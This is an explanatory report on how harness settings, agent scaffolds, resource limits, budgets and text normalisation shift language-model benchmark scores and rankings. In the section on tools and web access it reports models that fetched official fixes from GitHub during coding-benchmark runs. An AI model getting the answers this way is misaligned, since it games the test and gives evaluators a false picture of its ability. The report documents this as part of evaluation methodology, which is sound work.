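Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points under one method and trails by 27 under the other. The audit later used its own harness to generate new answers with a different prompt, and a judge model read them. Both models then averaged about 87% over the benchmark's five tasks. Each had come close to that score under one of the two original methods, so the large leads in the table probably come from the test set-up. The method that gives a model its higher score can also change from one benchmark to another. On the computer security questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 scored 80% by probabilities and 57% by written answers, the reverse of its pattern on RedSage-Bench.

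### What the settings do

A harness sets the prompt template, the worked examples, the sampling settings, the length limit and the stop sequence, as well as how the answer is read from the model's output. A bad choice for any one of these can make the score badly wrong.

In the cybersecurity audit, a stop sequence reduced Qwen3.6's score to 0.0%. RedSage-Bench's code stops the model at the first line break, which is harmless if the model replies with one letter. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and the first line break came before any answer, so every reply was empty. The score rose to 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model room to finish its reasoning, and stripped out the reasoning before looking for the answer.

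The length limit also invalidated GPT-5.4's score on SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark. SecEval's code limits replies to five tokens, enough for a few letters, but the Microsoft service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as replies, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the answer key, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

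A score near zero at least looks suspicious. Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K include a case that would be harder to notice:

| Length limit (tokens) | Replies cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A reader who saw only the 51.55% might conclude that the model was mediocre at arithmetic. Models that reason at length need an even higher token limit. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token on reasoning and scored 8.4%. A generous limit adds little computation, because most replies end well before it. In a second series of runs, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply from 290 to 293 tokens and changed seven final answers.

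Sampling settings usually matter less, but there are exceptions. The CyberMetric paper, which presents a set of cybersecurity questions, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released code sets no temperature, so the audit's runs of it always chose the most likely token. Switching to the documented settings changed the scores of eight of the ten models by three points or less. But Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, went from 17.2% to 57.2%. At the code's default, it tended to continue the wording of the instructions, and with random sampling it more often gave an answer in the required form.

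Worked examples need a fixed order as well as fixed content. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The source dataset's original order gave the lowest score. Testing five orders on one model can't show how large the effect usually is, but it shows that stating the number of examples doesn't fully describe a test.

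A shared harness doesn't correct the answer key, and it can't control what a company's service does with a request. It may also leave open which inference engine, the software that runs the weights, produces the replies. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines with the same weights, prompts, sampling settings and hardware. Some of that variation came from engine defaults that an evaluator could correct, and the rest came from small numerical differences that can change which token the model picks.

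Published descriptions often omit even the settings that a harness does control. Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation and the code of their eight benchmarks on nine settings each, 72 in all. The documentation didn't specify 36 of them and conflicted with the released code on eight others. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequence. The problem extends beyond cybersecurity. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a public database of about 230,000 evaluation results, in which model providers had disclosed the temperature less than a quarter of the time.

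### How far rankings move

Berriche and colleagues also tested how rankings change when every model and benchmark is evaluated the same way. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions from the eight benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own procedure and then with a common harness. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four specialised in cybersecurity. The harness standardised nine settings where the task allowed: prompt template, chat formatting, sampling, length limit, stop sequence, extractor, scoring rule, denominator and method of combining scores.

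Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark, while GPT-5.4 never moved more than one. On the MMLU computer security questions, all four specialised models fell three to seven places and Gemma-4 rose six. The correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order) was −0.47 on that benchmark, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six.

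These shifts don't include the stop-sequence and length-limit failures described above. GPT-5.4 has a shift of zero on SecEval, even though repairing its 0.3% score would have moved it from last place to first, so the original ranking must already use the repaired score. The RedSage-Bench ranking likewise uses Qwen3.6's score without the stop sequence. The shifts do include other severe failures, such as Gemma-4's on CyberMetric, where it rose five places as its score went from 4.0% to 95.2%.

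Standardising also brought the models' scores closer together. On CyberMetric, the original scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%, and the standardised scores from 85.2% to 96.2%. Most of the original spread therefore had little to do with knowledge of cybersecurity. Someone choosing a specialised model from the original table could have rejected one that scored nearly as high as the leader once the tests were standardised.

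The evidence for the shifts is good but has gaps. When the researchers resampled the questions, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. However, this check treats the original ranking as exact and ignores variation between repeated runs, and the MMLU set has only 100 questions. Berriche and colleagues also list four choices in the common harness that have defensible alternatives, including marking written answers instead of comparing probabilities, so the harness isn't a neutral reference.

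### Reversing a comparison without changing the models

Even reasonable evaluation settings can change which model wins. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied only settings they considered plausible in practice: four prompt templates, three sampling settings, zero, three or five worked examples, and the two ways of reading an answer. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. After leaving out impossible combinations, they had 612 scores, from 48 configurations per model on each of four benchmarks and 12 per model on CrowS-Pairs.

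For each pair of models, A and B, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which A beat B and those in which B beat A, then divided the smaller count by the total number of configurations. The result is the share of configurations in which the model with fewer wins came out ahead, and it can't exceed 50%. The table gives the least stable pair on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only |
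|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | not possible | 25.0% |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models opposite to the majority. Part of this comes from mixing configurations that compare probabilities with ones that score written answers, because no pair reversed when the harness only compared probabilities. On ToxiGen and XSTest, reversals were just as common among the written-answer configurations alone. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, the configurations produced all six possible rankings of the three models, so an evaluator could have found a reasonable-looking configuration that made any of them win.

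These percentages probably overstate how often settings reverse a real difference. A lead of any size counts as a win, and with about 295 questions per benchmark, a single score can have a standard error of nearly three points, so two models of similar quality would often swap places by chance. Larger models' scores may also vary less between settings on some tests. In a smaller comparison of four configurations, Qwen2.5's scores on XSTest varied by 35 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 32 billion. On TruthfulQA, though, the range grew from 49 to 63 points.

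Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% with the EleutherAI harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect, a package from the UK AI Security Institute. On BBQ, which the EleutherAI harness did not include, it scored 91.0% with HELM and 68.3% with Inspect.

Li and colleagues caution that the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, the EleutherAI harness compares the probabilities of complete answers, Inspect lists the options and compares the probabilities of their letters, and HELM joins each option to the question and ranks the results. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions. The gaps therefore can't be attributed to any one setting or taken as evidence that one package is more accurate than another. They do show that a benchmark's name and a list of common settings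 aren't enough to reproduce a score, so the description should also include the package and its version.

### One format for every model, or the best format for each

A shared harness spares researchers the work of implementing each benchmark themselves. Biderman and colleagues point out that every benchmark has quirks that a new implementation can get wrong. In ARC, a set of school science questions, every question has four options except one, which has five. MMLU's official score averages over questions, and averaging over its 57 subjects instead changes the result by several points. If everyone uses the same public code, such mistakes affect all models alike, and more people are likely to notice them. Shared code also lets readers repeat the test. The team behind a database described by IBM Research re-ran tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most results matched the official records, and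 the team traced the exceptions to faults in procedure.

The main objection is that a single format is fair only if it suits all models about equally well. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on the harder part of ARC in two formats. In the cloze format, the harness compares the probabilities of the answer texts. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters.

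| Model | Cloze format | MMLU format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads GPT-NeoX-20B by 12 points in the cloze format and by 46 in the MMLU format. GPT-NeoX-20B does no better than guessing in the MMLU format because it fails to follow the format. On the easier part of ARC, it scores 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the MMLU format. A harness that used the MMLU format for every model would be consistent but would still understate how many questions GPT-NeoX-20B can answer.

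People can also train models to suit a fixed format. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the exact format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the separators between parts of the prompt. If developers choose their own formats instead, they can try many and publish the score from the most flattering one. The EleutherAI harness gives developers some influence over its defaults. Its maintainers follow any procedure that most people who train models agree on, and use the benchmark's official code if there isn't one. One practical reason they give is that outsiders can't run some models, so they have to copy the developer's procedure to get a comparable figure.

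Verma suggests that the two designs measure different things. A common prompt shows how models respond to identical input, while each model's own chat template shows how they perform as people would normally deploy them. Using each model's own template is usually fairer for claims about knowledge or reasoning, provided that the questions, worked examples and marking rules stay the same and every model has enough room to finish. A strict common format makes more sense when following the format is part of the task, for instance because another program has to read the reply. If the ranking of two models depends on the format, the evaluator should publish both results, because neither alone supports the claim that one model is better.

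### Checks before the full run

Most of the failures in this section would have shown up in a small trial. The EleutherAI harness has options for running a few questions first and for saving every output with its mark. Three checks cover most of the risk:

1. **Reproduce a known score.** Run a model that has a published result for the same benchmark, harness version and settings. On the same 1,000 questions, a gap of more than about four points is too large to put down to chance. Repeat the check for each family of models where possible. In Verma's tests, a trial with Mistral-7B would have revealed a gap of only 1.6 points between the two ways of reading answers, and the evaluator might then have used the faulty configuration on Qwen.
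2. **Read 20 raw outputs from every model.** Choose them at random and read them before the extractor has changed anything. If a fault affects 10% of replies, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one case. For a fault that affects 1% the chance is only 18%, but such a fault can't move the score by more than a point. Twenty outputs would have been ample for Qwen3.6's empty replies and GPT-5.4's error messages. With probability scoring there is no text to read, so the evaluator should let the model write a few replies to the same prompts and check that the answer letter appears at the position the harness scores.
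3. **Look at the rate of invalid answers for each model.** Count empty replies, replies without a readable answer, failed requests and replies cut off at the length limit. An average over all models can hide a failure in one of them. CyberMetric's prompt ends by asking for the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec, one of the specialised models, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions, and Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored at least 96%. If one model's rate is much higher than the others', the evaluator should find the cause and run that model again before comparing any scores.

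## Comparing agents in a common scaffold or in each model's own

A question-and-answer test needs one reply per question. An agent test, such as fixing a bug in a software project, can take more than a hundred calls to the model, and other software has to carry out the model's requests between calls. That software is the scaffold. (Many papers call it a harness, the word they also use for the program that runs a benchmark.)

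At each step the scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. It also has rules for handling replies that hit the length limit and records that grow too long, and for deciding when to stop. The benchmark marks the files that remain at the end, which depend on both the model and the scaffold, so an agent score measures the two together. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, gives a result for each combination of model and scaffold.

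### How far a change of scaffold moves the score

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents through one harness. Its first 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software tasks, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold.

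Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect such gaps in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* and argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when comparable frontier models do long tasks.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a controlled experiment, Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller effects. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had rarely done. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the same run also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. On 447 easier tasks, the average score of four models differed by only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

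A few pairs of model and scaffold stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold's advantage with one model is therefore poor evidence that it will have an advantage with another.

A single run can also show a gap between scaffolds that isn't real. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, its score with mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points below its score with OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on the same benchmark and found that single-run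 scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with the same model and scaffold.

The studies probably disagree because they compared different kinds of scaffold. Liu and Han used mature products, while some of the largest gaps come from scaffolds that suit the task badly or that evaluators poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with the full version.

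Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much each part contributes across whole leaderboards. The analysis treats a run's ability, measured in log-odds of solving a task, as a sum:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

The three effects can be separated only if the same models ran in several scaffolds. Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds seem to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in just one scaffold, so that figure is unreliable. The estimates are better where models and scaffolds overlap, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

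| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping part (35 runs) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (143 runs) | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The model's share in the first row is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 54% to 93%. Teams also chose which models and scaffolds to pair, so the shares aren't causal effects. By 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard held 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds, but it too lacked many of the possible combinations, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes.

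Bulut's shares don't settle the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who restrict their claim to models of similar strength. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026 and score between 0.4% and 79.2%, and this wide range of models makes the model's share large. Models near the top of a leaderboard are closer together. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one common scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% in that scaffold to 55.4% in Claude Code. This increase comes from one model in two chosen scaffolds, so it shows only that the scaffold can matter more than the choice between models of similar strength. The scaffold matters much less when the choice is between a strong model and a weak one.

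### Tools, prompts, context and limits

Scaffolds differ greatly in how many tools they offer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of source code, counts no tools in Aider, where the user selects the material, and 35 in SWE-agent. More tools don't always help. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and in both Claude Opus 5 still solved about as many of the hard tasks as before.

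Web access had a far larger effect, because the official fixes are on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the network.

The prompt can prevent failures that have little to do with skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a prompt that tells the model not to modify the tests, because a sensible rewrite that renames a function would fail the original tests. The prompt also states the token budget, and the scaffold reports the remaining tokens to the model after every turn.

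Context handling matters once the record of a task approaches the model's context limit. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the record automatically, but Mini-SWE-agent does not. With Qwen3.8-27B, it exceeded the limit on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other two scaffolds solved only three of those 11, so the overflow caused fewer failures than the count of 11 suggests.

The limit on the length of a single reply probably explains much of OpenCode's deficit with that model. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code usually prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 OpenCode attempts ended when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose as expected, from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant.

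An evaluator who sets a time limit must decide how to score unfinished runs. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) stopped each run after 20 minutes and scored whatever code was there. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a passing patch. Counting every timeout as a failure would have marked those 22 wrong.

### Memory, processors and crashed runs

An agent installs packages and runs programs, so the machine it runs on can affect its score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and one scaffold under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing each task's memory and processor allowance to setting no limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference in score between the extremes.

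Between the strict setting and three times the allowance, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the allowance, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. A memory limit can therefore favour one model's habits over another's. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory.

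The effect of resources depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the machine stops the program, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes in use. It also advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluator has documented and matched the resources.

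Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted this calibration method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Evaluators can now also use the version number to see what to redo. When the first number changes, they rerun the agents; when the second changes, they re-score stored results; and when the third changes, the old scores still hold.

Some runs will still crash, and the rule for handling them affects the score, just as the rule for unreadable answers does. Dropping crashed runs from the denominator overstates the score if hard tasks crash more often, which Anthropic's results suggest can happen. Rerunning the lost tasks is better, but only under a rule written in advance. Arjmandi allowed up to two retries for infrastructure faults and none for a run that already had a grade. Even so, eight of the 800 planned runs never received a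 grade, and seven of those belonged to one model.

The rule must also separate the evaluator's faults from the agent's. A provider outage justifies another attempt, but exceeding a published memory or time limit doesn't, because working within the limit is part of the task. Liu and Han similarly score attempts that reach a limit and exclude those lost to infrastructure.

### Two aims that need different scaffolds

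A common scaffold allows agents to be compared under equal conditions, as a shared harness does for models on question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. Testing each model in its own scaffold also estimates what a customer would get, since most customers of such a product use the model only through it.

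Another reason developers now give for using a model's own scaffold is that they train the two together. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's statement that it "co-trained" the model Muse Spark 1.2 with its coding agent, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best in that pairing. The training data included recordings of the model working in Muse Code, filtered by rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping the good ones. Meta also trained the model on Muse Code's tools and on its methods for shortening long records and delegating work to sub-agents. A test in another scaffold doesn't measure the pairing that Meta deliberately built. But on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page, Meta also invites developers to use the next version of the model in their existing tools, where a score from Muse Code may not apply.

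A model's score can drop sharply outside the scaffold it was trained in. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared open models before and after training on recordings of agents at work. One trained model scored 49.7% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, the scaffold used in its training, but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The model it was built from scored 25.2% and 14.0%, so training added 24.5 percentage points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Another model scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the format of its tool requests.

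These were models of about 30 billion parameters, and results for frontier models are mixed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, found that the model's ability carried over well between scaffolds. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, in their developers' scaffolds and in a neutral one, and found average differences of only 1.25 points, in opposite directions. In its developer's scaffold, Opus scored 9 points lower on repository tasks but 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

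Supporters of native scaffolds object that a common scaffold can put some models at a disadvantage. Tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) support this objection. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, for every model. Three GPT-5.4 models scored between 4 and 15 points higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in Terminus-2. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

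The objection to native scaffolds is that developers can end up tuning them to the benchmark as well as to the model. A developer who sees which tasks fail can adjust the prompts, tools, time limits and error handling until more of them pass. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this benchmark-specific adaptation. It improves results on those tasks but may not help on others. One check is to run the same agent on new tasks. Nadgir and colleagues did this by adding 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, to CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from its code. The best agents in Codex CLI still scored near the maximum, which is evidence against heavy tuning in that case.

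The objection is strongest against a scaffold that a developer built for the benchmark and never released. It is weaker against one that customers can download, because they get the benefit of any tuning too. An evaluator who wants to estimate the performance users get should use the public release with its normal settings.

### When the two comparisons disagree

Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks once in each scaffold. The figures here are invented:

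| | Own scaffold | Common scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% ($1.80 per task) | 58% ($0.90 per task) |
| Model B | 66% ($0.80 per task) | 65% ($0.75 per task) |

Model A leads by 8 points when each model uses its own scaffold, but Model B leads by 7 in the common one. Each lead has a standard error of about 3 points even without pairing, so neither is likely to be due to chance alone. A gains 16 points from using its own scaffold and B gains 1, and this 15-point difference accounts for the whole change from A trailing by 7 to A leading by 8.

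Someone buying a finished coding agent has a reason to choose A. A company that will connect a model to its own software has better evidence for B, though it should still test both models in that software. Averaging each model's scores would give 66% for A and 65.5% for B, but this would hide the reversal, and neither average is the score of a system that anyone could use.

A's 16-point gain has at least three possible explanations. Its developer may have trained it with that scaffold, the scaffold may fit the benchmark unusually well, or the gain may come from higher spending, since the scaffold costs twice as much per task as the common one. An evaluator can test the effect of spending by running A in its own scaffold with a limit of $0.80 per task. If the score fell to 67%, spending would explain most of A's lead over B. New tasks would test whether the scaffold fits this benchmark unusually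 well, and a different common scaffold would show whether the original common scaffold had lowered A's score.

Real reversals look much like this. In CAIS's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, the developers' own reports put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%, while in Terminus-2 Opus leads by 56.7% to 50.5%. CAIS's own run of GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI reached only 54.7%, so part of OpenAI's reported lead did not reproduce. (The benchmark also had many faulty tasks at the time.)

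Nadgir and colleagues found a more extreme case on the 39 tasks of their corrected CORE-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% in Claude Code, a difference of one task. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, Opus solved every task and GPT-5.4 solved 51.3%. Opus's reasoning settings differed between its two runs, but GPT-5.4's did not, so GPT-5.4's 44-point drop isn't due to a change in reasoning effort. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would greatly underestimate what GPT-5.4 can do on these tasks.

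### Equal budgets

Agents usually do better with more attempts, tokens or time, so a fair comparison needs a stated budget. Agents given the same amount of one can still use very different amounts of the others.

| Equal unit | What to state | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Runs per task, and how many candidate solutions the scaffold produces before it submits one | Tokens, cost and time per attempt |
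| Tokens | Limits for new input, cached input and output, and what happens at the limit | Price per token, and how much text a token covers |
| Cost | The price list and its date, the treatment of cached input, and the limit per task | Time, and the result if prices change |
| Time | The limit, the hardware, and whether unfinished work counts | The speed of the model's service |

The simplest rule is to limit the number of attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0 required five trials per task and barred entrants from changing the time or machine limits (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026). But attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

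A token limit controls this but can change what the test measures. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Without the limit, all three scaffolds had scored about 83%. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, with lower scores for the scaffolds that typically produced more output. The model had no warning of the limit, so it could not try to use fewer tokens. To measure how well an agent works within a token limit, an evaluator has to run it again with the limit in force and stated in the prompt. A limit meant only to stop runaway attempts should be generous. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output and 20 million of cached input per task, and has seen models reach these limits only in abnormal cases such as endless loops.

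Cost allows a comparison between models whose tokens have different prices:

cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Cached input is text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier record of a task, and it usually costs much less than new input. Some services include cached tokens in their count of input tokens, and others report them separately. Arjmandi's software at first applied one convention to all services, which overstated the cost of some runs by a factor of 5 to 8. By the corrected figures, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own scaffold for Opus 4.8, but records are missing for 58 runs, so it is uncertain which scaffold cost more.

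Cost per solved task is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. In the invented example, A costs $1.80 / 0.74, or $2.43, in its own scaffold, and B costs $1.21. The figure is useful alongside the score but can't replace it, because an agent that solves only the easiest tasks may look cheap.

Equal time is the hardest limit for outside evaluators to enforce, because a busy service slows the agent down. Anthropic noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't formally measured the effect. Time limits make the most sense when users would face a deadline in practice.

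### How to report both results

The most informative design is to run every model in the same reference scaffold and also in the scaffold its developer recommends. Bulut advises leaderboards to test every new model in a reference scaffold, and to test a few strong models in every new scaffold. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page already combines results from its own simple scaffold with results from Claude Code and Codex. Its common scaffold includes editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, which reduces the disadvantage to either company's models.

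The two scores should appear side by side, with the following details for each:

- the exact model and its reasoning setting, and the scaffold with its version and any changes to it
- the tools, the network access and the rule for shortening long records
- the number of attempts, the limits on tokens, cost and time, and the average amounts used
- the memory and processor limits, and how the evaluator enforced them
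- the number of runs lost to infrastructure, the retry rule and the denominator
- the results of at least one unchanged rerun, so that readers can compare the gap between scaffolds with the gap between repeats.

For the invented example, a fair headline would say that A solves more tasks when each model uses its own scaffold, though at about twice B's cost per solved task, and that B solves more in the common scaffold. If the evaluator can run only one of the two tests, the headline should name the scaffold along with the model.

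## Turning raw output into an answer that can be marked

When an agent fixes a bug, the harness can run tests on the files it leaves behind. On most other benchmarks, the model produces only text, which must be turned into an answer before the harness can mark it. Researchers call nearly everything that happens in between "post-processing", a term that covers three different operations.

| Operation | Examples | What the score describes |
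|---|---|---|
| Cleaning one output | Extracting a letter, normalising spelling, repairing broken formatting | The model, if the step adds nothing that the output didn't contain |
| Choosing among several outputs | Majority vote, best-of-n, refinement loops | The model together with the procedure that samples and chooses |
| Dropping items before averaging | Leaving out replies with no readable answer | The model on the items that remain, which may be easier or harder than the full set |

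If the cleaning step does part of the work, the score no longer measures the model alone. A rule that turns "the answer is (c)" into C adds nothing, but if a second model finishes a calculation the first left incomplete, the score reflects both models. Choosing among several replies always makes the score depend on the selection method as well as the model. Readers may want that combined score, since some products also sample several replies and pick one. Dropping items is harmless only when the cause is unrelated to the questions or the model, such as an outage at the provider.

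### Normalising a transcript

Normalisation means rewriting equivalent forms in one standard form before comparing them. Speech recognition depends on it heavily. The usual measure there is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the reference transcript. A lower score is better.

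Suppose the reference is "it cost twenty two dollars" and the system's output is "it cost $22". The first two words match. The scorer pairs "$22" with "twenty" as a wrong word and counts "two" and "dollars" as missing, which makes three errors in five words, an error rate of 60%. A normaliser that writes amounts as digits changes the reference to "it cost $22", and the error rate falls to 0%.

The raw error rate is misleading as well as harsh. The output "it cost $32" gives the wrong price but has the same 60% error rate as the right price in digits. "It cost thirty two dollars" is also wrong, yet its error rate is only 20%. After normalisation, both wrong outputs have an error rate of 33%, because the reference now has three words and one of them doesn't match.

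Most of the speech recognition field uses the same normaliser, the code that OpenAI released with its Whisper model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, uses it too. The code rewrites number words as digits in English but does only basic clean-up in other languages, so a German transcript with "22" where the reference has "zweiundzwanzig" counts as wrong. Many of these languages have no well-tested public tool for normalising numbers. A multilingual ranking therefore partly measures whether each system writes numbers the way the reference does.

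The rules in a normaliser can also change which model ranks higher. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) compared six versions of Whisper on cockpit speech. On raw text, the Large version had an error rate of 68.5% and the smaller Turbo version 70.2%. An English normaliser reversed their order, with Turbo at 48.9% and Large at 52.1%. With a normaliser for numbers, Large had the lower error rate, as it did on raw text.

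Punctuation can have a similar effect. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) ranked systems that remove noise from recordings by how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed the result. Two of the recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec2, don't output punctuation. When the scoring kept punctuation instead of removing it, the ranking of the noise-removal systems changed in 18.6% of samples with QuartzNet and 16.6% with wav2vec2. Scoring punctuation makes sense for captions, but only with a recogniser that can produce it.

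A model can also score better by learning the habits of the people who wrote the reference. *asr_eval* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on a dataset teaches a model that dataset's spelling choices, which lowers its error rate even if it recognises speech no better. Normalising the text didn't fully remove this effect. A stricter remedy is a reference that lists every acceptable version of a phrase.

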